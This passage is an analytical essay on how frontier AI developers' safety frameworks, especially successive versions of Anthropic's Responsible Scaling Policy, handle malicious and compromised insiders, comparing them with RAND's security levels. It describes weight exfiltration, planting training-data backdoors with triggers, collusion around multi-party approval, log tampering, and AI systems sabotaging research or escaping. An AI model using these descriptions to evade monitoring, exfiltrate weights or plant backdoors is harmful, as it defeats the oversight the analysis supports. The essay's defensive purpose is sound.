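# Malicious and compromised insiders in the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

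## What an insider can do at an AI company

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them publish a safety framework, a policy that states which severe risks from its models the company assesses and what safeguards it will apply. Public debate about those risks mostly concerns outsiders, such as a terrorist who asks a chatbot about pathogens or a foreign intelligence service that breaks into a data centre. Insiders have an advantage over outsiders because they know how the developer's systems work and have authorized access to them, which lets them reach models and files that the company keeps from everyone else.

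### What a developer holds

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the asset that gets the most attention. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

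Developers also hold models with reduced safeguards. Before releasing a model, engineers train it to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but they keep versions without these protections for their own work. A version that does not refuse is usually called a "helpful-only" model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had helpful-only snapshots of it during training and used one in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology. An early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement.

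An insider can also tamper with the training pipeline, the chain of data, code and automated grading that produces a finished model. Write access to any part of it lets them change what later models learn. Delaney and colleagues name three places where a saboteur could work: synthetic training text, the practice environments in which a model learns by reward, and the AI systems that grade its answers. They warn that the effects could compound over time.

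System instructions, the text a developer puts before a conversation to steer the model, are a simpler target because changes to them take effect without retraining. The safeguard plans Anthropic published in October 2024 include adjusting the model's prompting as a stopgap to reinforce safety rules when engineers cannot immediately patch a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse). An insider could presumably use the same kind of edit to loosen the rules just as quickly.

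Users' conversations are the remaining asset. In the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) committed to keeping the inputs and outputs of its future, more dangerous models for at least 30 days, in some cases on the customer's side, to help in an emergency. These logs help catch people who misuse the models, but they are also worth stealing. Privacy is largely outside the policy's scope, because Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophes on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and listed customer privacy among its other work.

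### Who counts as an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider in *Defining Insider Threats* as any person who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. This broad definition suits AI companies, whose models often run on other firms' machines. A technician at a cloud provider who can reach the servers that hold the weights is an insider by this definition, even though another company employs him and the developer may have no say in his vetting. Anthropic (2024) described internal users more narrowly as "our employees" in the second version of the RSP, but it also required itself to document how its models would meet the policy's criteria in a partner's environment, where the safeguards may differ.

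Insiders who cause harm can be malicious, compromised or careless. A malicious insider knowingly uses access to do damage, such as an engineer who is passed over for promotion and deletes the test results on which a release depends. A compromised insider's access serves an outside party that has either taken over the account or bribed, coerced or recruited the person. One example is a researcher with gambling debts who sells the use of his login. A careless insider causes harm unintentionally, for instance by leaving the password to a model server in a document that the whole company can read.

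The line between malicious and compromised insiders is blurry. The indebted researcher knows what he is doing, and CISA would class him as a collusive threat, a subset of malicious threats. A researcher whose laptop a hacker controls may not know that anything is wrong. When someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very difficult to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account, according to a piece in Security Magazine.

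How an insider threat arises matters more when a company is choosing its defences than after an incident, because a background check does not stop someone from using a stolen password, and a strong login does not prevent bribery. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists financial pressure, foreign recruitment and ideology among the ways insiders become compromised. It also warns of deceptive remote-hiring schemes, in which the new employee may be working for someone else from the first day. It considers the commercial background checks that most technology companies use insufficient against such threats. Careless staff are a concern here mainly because their mistakes can give access to someone with worse intentions.

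### One employee and three harms

Delaney and colleagues distinguish three things a rogue insider might do with an internal model: misuse it, steal its weights (usually called "exfiltration"), or maliciously modify it. A hypothetical employee, Vera, shows why the distinction matters for safeguards. She is an engineer on a team that tests new models for biological risk. She has a helpful-only model for her work, and she has come to sympathize with a group that wants to release a pathogen.

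Vera begins by misusing the running model, asking it for help with the group's plan. A member of the public who tried this would face the model's refusals, then classifiers (separate models that screen questions and answers), and might lose the account. Vera may face none of these, partly because of her job. Evaluators need to know what a model could do for someone who had broken its safeguards or stolen it, so Anthropic planned in 2024 to test models without the safety mechanisms that could obscure their abilities. Staff also handle models part-way through training, before anyone has trained them to refuse. Filters in the public product do not screen a researcher who reaches the model by another route. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of very advanced models account for internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces".

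The company can stop Vera by limiting who gets such a model and monitoring how they use it. Anthropic promised in 2023 that for its next level of models it would extend automated detection to internal use, log all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and monitor the logs for abnormal activity. But Vera's job is to ask about pathogens, so a monitor that flags the topic will flag her whole team every day, and someone will then have to separate her private project from her assignments.

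Suppose that the group now wants the model for itself, and Vera tries to copy the weights. Refusals and classifiers would not stop her, because she does not need to prompt the model. Anthropic judged that, after a theft, further training could almost certainly remove these safeguards for less than 1% of the original training cost. Stopping her depends on the security around the files. In its October 2024 plans, which it called non-binding, Anthropic described research tools that work without direct access to the weights. Anyone who did need access would get it only temporarily, after giving a justification, confirming with a hardware device and obtaining an employee's approval. Requiring at least two people for a sensitive action is called multi-party authorization. The plans also included decoys, such as fake weight files, which no one has a legitimate reason to open.

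Instead of stealing the weights, Vera could tamper with the model. Tampering is any unauthorized change to a model, its training data, its instructions or its safeguards. She might add examples to the training data secretly so that the public version answers questions it would otherwise refuse whenever they contain a certain phrase. Engineers call this a backdoor and the phrase its trigger.

A test that Anthropic designed in 2023 to measure whether a model can act on its own illustrates how narrow such a change can be. The model under test had to retrain a small open model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday and otherwise behave normally, so an inspector who did not ask about birthdays would have found little wrong. The model under test passed if the retrained model insulted the examiner in response to at least five of ten variants of the birthday question and answered at least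 eight of ten ordinary questions reasonably.

Neither filters designed for public users nor controls against copying the weights prevent this. Vera needs only permission to add data or code, which is part of ordinary work. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) makes the same point about insiders in general: because they have legitimate access, they can poison training data or insert a trigger without the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need. The relevant safeguards are review of every code change by a second person, records of where each component came from, and compartmentalization, which limits each employee to the systems the job requires. Review is probably weakest for data, because a training set can contain millions of examples, far more than a colleague can read.

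The hardware device and the second approver would both hinder an intruder who had taken over Vera's laptop without her help. If Vera had taken a bribe, she would press the device herself and have a plausible reason ready, so the main remaining safeguard would be the approver's judgement.

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders by means, motive and opportunity. Vetting addresses motive, though they caution that even excellent vetting cannot remove the risk and that foreign agents are hard to catch. Access limits and monitoring address opportunity. Means are the insider's own skills plus whatever the internal model offers beyond publicly available models. If it offers very little more, an insider gains little by misusing it instead of a public model, so a developer could argue that the extra risk is small. This argument weakens as models become more capable, and it is hard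 to make at all for a helpful-only version of an unreleased model.

### How a capability threshold triggers safeguards

Safety frameworks tie a model's safeguards to what the model can do, usually through capability thresholds. In 2024, Anthropic defined a capability threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, at which the risk would rise meaningfully under the existing safeguards and the company would need to strengthen them. One such threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

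Under Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), staff first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to undergo a full assessment. Either a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements was enough. If so, staff ran the full tests with safety mechanisms removed and wrote a report arguing that the model remained far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the argument held. If it did not, the policy called for more protection even though the result was in doubt: the company had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and move up to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its next set of safeguards. The company made these promises to itself and the public, and Anthropic (2026)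 still calls the RSP a voluntary framework.

A capability threshold measures only the model, so a company may employ someone like Vera for years before any model reaches the level at which its framework calls for strong internal controls.

### Deployment risks and containment risks

In the first RSP, Anthropic divided the risks at each safety level into two classes. Deployment risks arise from the active use of a model, and include harm by members of the public and misuse by "compromised or malicious" internal users. Containment risks arise from merely possessing a powerful model, because someone might steal it and use it to make weapons, or it might escape on its own during internal use. Deployment measures determined when the company could use a model, and containment measures determined when it could start or continue training one.

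"Deployment" here includes internal use, so Vera's questions to the helpful-only model are a deployment risk even if no customer ever sees that model. Her attempt to steal the weights is a containment risk. The company had to be ready for that risk before it trained a dangerous model, because weights can be stolen before a model is released.

Tampering fits the scheme less well because a backdoor does its damage when the model is used, possibly by people who know nothing about it, but planting one is a breach of the systems in which the model is made. Anthropic covered part of the problem in the security appendix of its 2023 policy, where it called for a tamper-proof process for building and releasing software. A year later, Anthropic organized the safeguards into Deployment Standards and Security Standards. The Security Standards were meant to protect models from "unauthorized access, theft,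 or compromise" and to maintain their integrity. Tampering therefore came under the Security Standards, whose detailed tests were mainly about theft.

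## How Anthropic's policy has treated insiders since 2023

Anthropic issued nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, and four of them changed what it promised about its own staff. Version 1.0 contained specific controls on internal use. Version 2.0 replaced most of these with outcomes the company had to achieve, and version 2.2 narrowed the range of insiders it had to defend against. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do.

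| Version | Harm covered | Insiders covered | Strength of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Misuse of a running model, theft of weights, tampering with the software build process | "Compromised or malicious" internal users | Promise by Anthropic alone, with a pause in training if it could not comply; most insider controls start at ASL-3 |
| 2.0 and 2.1 (October 2024, March 2025) | Misuse, theft, loss of integrity | For misuse, all employees; for security, all except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Promise to reach an outcome; the specific controls are in a separate, non-binding plan |
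| 2.2 (May 2025) | Same as 2.0 | For misuse, all employees; for security, only those who cannot get access to systems that process weights and do not act for a state | Same as 2.0 |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026), existing protections | Misuse for chemical or biological weapons, theft | Trusted users with exemptions from filters; for theft, presumably the same insiders as in 2.2 | Promise to maintain or improve ASL-3 |
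| 3.0 to 3.4, company plan for automated research | Theft, sabotage and manipulated training, mainly through detection | Human insiders and AI systems | Stated plan, with a dated goal that is not a hard commitment |
| 3.0 to 3.4, industry-wide recommendation | Any catastrophic harm, including through internal tools and modified models | Employees and contractors with the highest level of access | Does not bind Anthropic unless certain conditions about competitors hold |

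### Version 1.0: specific controls on internal use

When the first version took effect, Anthropic placed its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. To protect the weights of models at that level from insiders, Anthropic promised to give access only to people whose jobs required it and to set up a "robust insider threat detection program". It presented these measures as protection for its intellectual property, since it did not think possessing such a model was very dangerous.

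Starting at ASL-3, Anthropic would monitor internal use with automated detection and keep logs for at least 30 days. The detection would also cover its distribution partners, the companies that offer Anthropic's models to their own customers. The logs would cover all internal use, including testing, research and using a model's answers to train another model. The last use matters for tampering because if Vera, the hypothetical engineer on the biological-risk team, asked a model to write the poisoned examples for her backdoor, the request would be in the log. Anthropic specified a prompt response to alarms, but not who would read the logs or how fast.

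Anthropic also promised to restrict knowledge of training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings that govern a training run) to employees who needed it. Someone who knows how to train a dangerous model may be able to build another one without stealing any weights, and Anthropic said the rule was partly meant to limit the spread of dangerous models. It had already begun to classify its proprietary data but was still working toward fully compartmentalizing its code.

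A security appendix added more measures for ASL-3. Staff would reach the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and would know that the company monitored their activity. Sensitive actions would need more than one person. An internal team with continuing access to designs and code would simulate attacks to test the defences against insiders. Anthropic described these measures as "themes" that it committed to, and said it wanted to enforce security through code where possible rather than rely on staff to follow rules.

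One requirement was poorly suited to internal use. Before ASL-3 models could produce outputs "externally or internally", expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had to try and fail to get help with catastrophic misuse from the deployed model. Anthropic expected this to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. A helpful-only model could not pass this test. Anthropic did allow for exceptions in which a small group of vetted users could get models with dangerous abilities if they had a beneficial purpose and enough oversight. But it wrote this provision with cases such as outside cancer researchers in mind, and did not explain how it would apply to its own test teams.

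The policy's strictest proposals on insiders concerned ASL-4, a level Anthropic had not yet defined. As an early guess, it wrote that stealing a model should be prohibitively costly for a state, "even with the help of a significant number of employees and the model itself". Possible measures included secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use for classified material, and attack tests that started from privileged internal accounts. Automated systems would monitor all internal and external use for attempts to cause harm, steal weights or change training runs. An alarm would trigger a shutdown, and outside auditors would check the measures. Anthropic thought such security would need new research and several years of planning.

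Anthropic made a strong commitment in version 1.0, promising to pause training or delay deployment if it could not meet the requirements for a model's level. But it had no ASL-3 model in September 2023, so the controls on internal use were promises about future models.

### Version 2.0: outcomes instead of prescribed controls

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it had made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. From then on, the policy set a standard and listed what the company had to show to meet it.

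By version 2.2, which kept the structure of 2.0, Anthropic's policy had dropped several of the 2023 details on insiders. It no longer set a 30-day minimum for internal logs and instead required the company to keep whatever logs were necessary for monitoring and for responding to attacks. The ASL-3 standards no longer mentioned controls requiring several people or a need-to-know rule for training techniques. Instead, they required general categories of control, such as access management, monitoring of access to the weights, and traps for attackers. One of the few remaining numbers was an estimate that meeting the ASL-3 Security Standard would require roughly 5–10% of employees to do security or related work. The policy kept the basic ASL-2 rule that an insider risk program should tie access to job roles.

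A reasonable argument for the change is that 30 days may be far too short to catch an employee who slowly tampers with training data. In that case, a company that commits to an outcome should keep its logs for longer. But a fixed rule is easier to check, because an auditor can quickly find out whether logs go back 30 days. To judge whether a company has kept all "necessary" logs, the auditor must also decide which attacks the company should expect.

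Version 2.0 also dealt with the red-teaming problem by keeping intensive red-teaming only for systems open to the general public. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted outside users, Anthropic would instead require a combination of access controls and monitoring. The trusted-user criterion in version 2.2 requires Anthropic to set criteria for when it may share a model with reduced safeguards, and to show that other controls give "equivalent levels of assurance". It lists vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident procedures as examples of such controls, but none of them is compulsory.

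Under this criterion, Anthropic would decide that Vera's team needs a helpful-only model, then argue that its checks on the team protect the world about as well as the public filters do. It is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate this, because red-teamers can attack a filter thousands of times and count how often it fails, but there is no similar test of whether a company has judged an engineer's loyalty correctly. In practice, much depends on who accepts the argument. Under version 2.2, staff present it in a Safeguards Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is good enough before they share it with the board.

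### The security plan published with version 2.0

A non-binding plan on Anthropic's website, dated the same day as version 2.0, included many of the details that Anthropic had removed from the policy. Anthropic wrote that many of the security measures were already in place but did not identify which ones.

The plan would give employees different clearance levels, sort data by sensitivity and set specific permissions for each role. These permissions would cover training techniques and hyperparameters, so the plan kept the need-to-know rule of 2023. Dividing systems into compartments would limit how much any one account could reach, which Anthropic expected to reduce both insider risk and damage from outside attacks.

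Anthropic's central idea for protecting model weights was that nobody should have permanent, high-privilege access to them. Employees would have to request temporary access, which would come with the fewest permissions the task allowed. Anthropic combined multi-party authorization for this access with mandatory review of production code, presumably because an employee who could change the access system without review could grant themselves permission. The security team would also review changes to infrastructure.

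Other measures were meant to catch someone who got past these barriers. Anthropic planned to collect its main security logs in one system and search them automatically for unusual access to weights and other valuable files. The decoy weight files would add a warning with few false alarms. Every laptop would run only approved software, making it harder for an employee to install a tool for copying large files. External red teams would simulate insider attacks, and an insider threat program would teach staff about the risk and encourage them to report it.

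The plan offers more against theft than against misuse. Its deployment section describes filters for general users and a vetting process for outside partners who want looser safeguards, in which Anthropic would assess their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use. It does not describe an equivalent process for employees. Anthropic may still vet its staff, but a reader could not tell from the plan what checks Vera had passed before she got her model.

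Multi-party authorization also has a weakness that the ASL-4 sketch anticipated. One approver stops a lone thief, but two employees working together can approve each other's requests unless the system chooses the approver or alerts a third person.

### The narrowing of May 2025

Version 2.1, of March 2025, added and clarified capability thresholds but did not change the treatment of insiders. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated ASL-3, and its only listed change concerned insiders. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard. A revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, with Anthropic reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the level of risk.

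In this footnote, "sophisticated" refers to an insider's access rather than skill. Sophisticated insider risk comes from people who have permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, while basic insider risk comes from insiders with neither. A new researcher who can request an hour on such a system is therefore a sophisticated insider even if she knows little about security, and a payroll clerk who used to work as a hacker is a basic one.

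This makes it unclear where Vera belongs. Any server that runs a model processes its weights, so on a literal reading anyone who uses an internal model has access to such a system. That would leave very few technical employees within scope. Anthropic probably meant something narrower, since its 2024 plan included research tools that let staff work with a model without accessing the weights. On that reading, Vera is a basic insider as long as she uses those tools and cannot request anything more.

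The exclusion applies only to the Security Standard. The footnote describes the risks from these insiders as out of scope "for ASL-3" in general, but it is attached to that standard's list of attackers, and Anthropic named only that standard when it described the change in its changelog. The Deployment Standard kept its reference to employees and its criterion on trusted users. Under version 2.2, Anthropic therefore remained responsible for guarding against Vera's attempts to get help with a pathogen from a running model, even if not against her attempt to copy the weights.

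It is less clear whether the exclusion of sophisticated insiders extends to tampering. The Security Standards cover tampering, and the ASL-3 version required Anthropic to keep compromised components out of the systems used to build models. If the standard excludes sophisticated insiders entirely, it does not cover an engineer with access to the weights who plants a backdoor. Anthropic did not discuss this case in its explanation, which dealt with theft by people and sabotage by AI systems.

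A second gap existed before May 2025, because crossing a capability threshold did not always trigger both the deployment and security standards. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required ASL-3 deployment and security. The threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic required only ASL-3 security, plus an argument that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own. The ASL-3 deployment standard's rule on trusted users would therefore not have applied to a model that crossed only the research threshold.

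Anthropic could still do more than the narrower standard required. It called its controls against basic insiders "robust" and promised to strengthen its protections further as it prepared for higher levels of security. The narrowing changed what the company had to show before claiming to meet ASL-3, but may have left the controls themselves unchanged.

### Version 3: company plans and industry-wide recommendations

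Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was that the risk from AI depends on what all developers do, so a company that stopped to build safeguards while others carried on might leave the world less safe. A table in the new policy covers four dangerous capabilities or uses of AI. For each, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do and what it recommends for the whole industry.

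The main measures against human insiders are in the row on automated research. Under version 3.4, this threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the doubling looks likely to lead to further acceleration.

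Anthropic plans to collect records of its important development work and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders. It recommends that developers go much further and make a strong argument that even malicious employees with "maximal levels of access" will not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, along with compartmentalization, controls or monitoring strong enough to stop employees and contractors, including the chief executive, from getting around the policy. The argument must also account for unauthorized changes to models.

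This recommendation covers the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic had left out of the ASL-3 Security Standard nine months earlier, since the May 2025 definition of that group includes insiders with maximal access. It also explicitly covers misuse and tampering, whereas version 2.2 did not make clear whether it covered tampering by these insiders. If Anthropic had made the recommendation a commitment, it would be the strongest promise on insiders in any version of the RSP.

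Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommendations. They guide its planning and policy work, but bind it only under conditions set out in an appendix. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will require a strong argument along the lines of the recommendations. It will delay development if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protection. Anthropic makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. For example, if a rival introduced a much better way of monitoring employees who use helpful-only models, and Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to reach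 the same standard but would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the older policy was also conditional. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. The difference, they write, is that the company used to begin with strong safeguards that it might relax, and now begins with weaker ones that it might strengthen. They criticize the weaker commitments on future security, but on balance think being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises that a company will not follow in practice.

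Anthropic made its main cut to protection against insiders in version 2.2, in May 2025, nine months before it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Under versions 2.0 and 2.1, the ASL-3 Security Standard covered theft by employees with full access to the weights, except those who were highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Version 2.2 withdrew that promise. Anthropic's tentative 2023 sketch of ASL-4 went further, but the company never developed it into a detailed standard. Version 2.2 described ASL-4 security as protection against theft by states, without mentioning help from employees, and version 3.0 dropped the ASL-4 standards. The new recommendation restores, as an ambition, the protection Anthropic promised before version 2.2, and it makes no exception for insiders who work for a state.

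The two rows on chemical and biological weapons do not mention employees. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including access controls for trusted users who are exempt from its filters. This promise does not depend on competitors, and it is the one that applies most directly to Vera's use of a helpful-only model. But it is brief, and the policy no longer requires alternative controls to give equivalent assurance. The matching recommendation covers people who misuse products or steal weights, but not an evaluator who misuses an internal tool. A developer could follow it completely without addressing Vera's case until its models reached the much higher threshold for automated research.

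Versions 3.1 to 3.4 left the wording of these insider measures unchanged, though version 3.4 restricted what staff may read. Anthropic had promised to share its unredacted Risk Reports, the periodic public assessments of its models and safeguards, with all staff who have regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of the staff with regular clearance receive minimally redacted versions. Anthropic explained that some information is sensitive enough to need more compartmentalization, especially as the company grows. The change limits what a disloyal employee can learn about the company's defences, but it also means fewer colleagues can check the full report.

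### The "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of safety goals with target dates, gives more detail on the company's plan for insiders. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have complete, central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to analyse them. The analysis would look for security threats and concerning behavior by insiders, both human and AI, and help check whether anybody had manipulated a model's training.

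The logs that Anthropic promised in 2023 recorded staff's prompts to a model and the model's responses. The new records would cover the work of building models, which makes them more useful against tampering. If Vera added examples to a training set, the record could show when she did it and what she changed, and an AI system could read far more of the data than a colleague could. Engineers might then find her backdoor before the company released the model. Records help less against theft, because an investigation cannot bring back weights that someone has already copied. How much the goal would help against misuse depends on whether Anthropic counts an evaluator's conversations with a model as critical development activity.

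The system would also need protection from insiders. An engineer who can delete entries from the central record, or adjust the AI that searches it, can hide her own work. The usual solution is to give control of the logs to people whose own work the logs don't record.

The goal is less firm than the policy's wording suggests. In the column for company plans, Anthropic writes that it will "achieve" this state, but the Roadmap heading uses the phrase "moving toward". When it introduced the Roadmaps, Anthropic described their contents as public goals against which it would grade its progress, and said explicitly that they were not hard commitments. Williams and Freund object that the company sets its own goals and judges for itself whether it has met them. Anthropic partly addresses this objection for models that cross the threshold for automated research, since it plans to publish the status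 of these measures and any noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer.

The timetable is tight because the monitoring is due in early 2027, and Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as then. A second goal is to harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise weights or training. Anthropic aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list by the target date of 1 July 2027.

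In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its work on a mock secure research environment, one of its experimental security projects, from 15 May to 30 September so that more people could work on general hardening. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks, which would make it harder for an employee to send weights outside the company, were feasible within one or two years. In the same month it removed a data retention goal from the Roadmap, saying that it was running a major project on retention for certain future models and did not need a separate deadline.

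### Changes after July 2026

Anthropic kept revising the Roadmap after version 3.4. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic completed its internal red-teaming goal on 6 October and removed it from the list on 19 October. The goal was to test whether the kind of attack that outsiders attempt could get around the filters on biological weapons.

A month later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. This second-hand summary is weak evidence. If that part is the row on automated research, Anthropic has reached the threshold at which it recommends that developers defend against employees with maximal access. Its own plan to monitor insiders would still be a public goal, not a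 hard commitment.

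## The case for and against leaving some insiders out of scope

When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025, it argued that guarding against its most trusted staff would barely reduce the risk from its models. This position can be compared with *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND on which attackers an AI company should be able to stop and what that would take.

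### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked the experts how feasible each was for five categories of attacker, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one category of attacker and all weaker ones.

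| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access for relevant groups of employees only, and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, and the company tracks copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Insider threat program, multi-party authorization, limits on how many people can reach the weights |
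| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Advanced insider threat program, occasional integrity tests of employees, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone, and a completely isolated network for weights not in production use |

RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, but warned that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, they become a main target of the defences. RAND put employees in the same category as crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment. Some of the defences against insiders and outside hackers also overlap, since a hacker who takes over an engineer's laptop gets the engineer's access.

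Under the SL3 measures, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and no more than 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network. Up to 100 more loosely supervised researchers could run their own code on the weights, but only through a system that limits how much data comes out. At RAND's example quota of one gigabyte a month, a lone researcher would need more than 80 years to extract a one-terabyte model. RAND advised companies to assume that a useful stolen copy could be at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to about eight years. Ten researchers working together could extract that smaller copy in ten months.

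RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

RAND defined its categories by the resources behind an operation. An employee who steals weights out of anger therefore belongs at SL3, while one who works for a foreign intelligence service presumably belongs at SL4 or SL5 with that service. RAND looked only at the theft of weights, so its levels do not measure how well a company prevents misuse or tampering by its own engineers.

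It is uncertain whether anyone can reach the top levels. In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. RAND did not say this about SL4, but expected it to reduce productivity far more than SL3 and perhaps to require companies to change how they set up data centres. The experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

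A later report, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, contains a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The design makes SL5 look more attainable than it did in 2024, although a design alone does not prove that SL5 can be achieved. It covers only inference, the running of finished models, and accepts limited connectivity and fixed software. Researchers developing a model change their software constantly, so the design would not suit the place where an engineer like Vera works.

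### What Anthropic excluded and why

Anthropic listed "internal employees" among the attackers that its ASL-3 Security Standard should stop, but a footnote put "risks from sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. The footnote's definitions of sophisticated and basic insiders overlap. A researcher who is allowed to request access to systems that process model weights, but has not yet done so, counts as sophisticated because she "can request time-limited access" and as basic because she "does not have persistent or time-limited access".

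Despite the similar names, Anthropic's ASL-3 is weaker than RAND's SL3 in one respect. Both cover roughly the same outsiders, including organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations and corporate espionage teams, but ASL-3 leaves out the employees best placed to steal a model.

Excluding state-compromised insiders is easier to defend. Anthropic also put states that specifically target the company, for example through "insider compromise", out of scope. It reasoned that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase such a state's ability to do harm, and that further testing should confirm this. A government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps people with an undergraduate science degree. RAND's doubts about SL5 are also a practical reason for the exclusion, since a company can hardly promise a defence if nobody knows how to build it.

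Neither point applies to an engineer who is disgruntled or sympathizes with terrorists. For such insiders, Anthropic relied on two arguments about how its models could lead to a catastrophe. In the weapons scenario, harm comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, so the few employees who could steal one do not change the risk much. In the AI research scenario, the danger is generally that AI systems sabotage the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal a model.

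### Whether one theft can reach many people

The weapons argument assumes that very few people want to build a biological or chemical weapon. An unguarded model then becomes more dangerous as more people use it, because its users are more likely to include one of those few. Anthropic thought that a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than a theft to give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model. This comparison seems right, because anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak and post it online, while only some employees can copy the weights.

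But a single thief can also give a model to many people by publishing it. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and concluded that someone who has the weights faces few barriers to misusing them. It counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Most people do not own hardware that can run a frontier model, but someone who does could sell access to everyone else.

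A company can patch a jailbreak, but a published model stays available. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people use a jailbreak for ten days before the company fixes it, which makes 10,000 person-days of unguarded use. If the same number of people use a leaked model for three years, the total is about 1.1 million person-days. The leak would have to be about 110 times less likely than the jailbreak for the expected exposure to be equal. It may well be that unlikely, and the gap in exposure would shrink if freely available models caught up with the leaked one during those three years. But even if jailbreaks are more likely than thefts, that alone doesn't show that thefts hardly matter.

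A theft can also be dangerous without giving many people access to the model. The number of users matters for a public release because most of them are harmless. If Vera copies the weights for a group that already plans to release a pathogen, the model reaches only people who should not have it. Anthropic kept terrorist organizations in scope as attackers, but under its footnote the group is out of scope if it recruits an engineer with access to the weights and in scope if it hacks in from outside.

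A thief may also want to keep the model private. An employee who sells it to a rival company would earn less if everyone else had it too, and a rival has no obvious wish to help terrorists. Anthropic's reasoning holds up well for such a theft because the damage is mainly commercial.

### Whether theft matters for AI research

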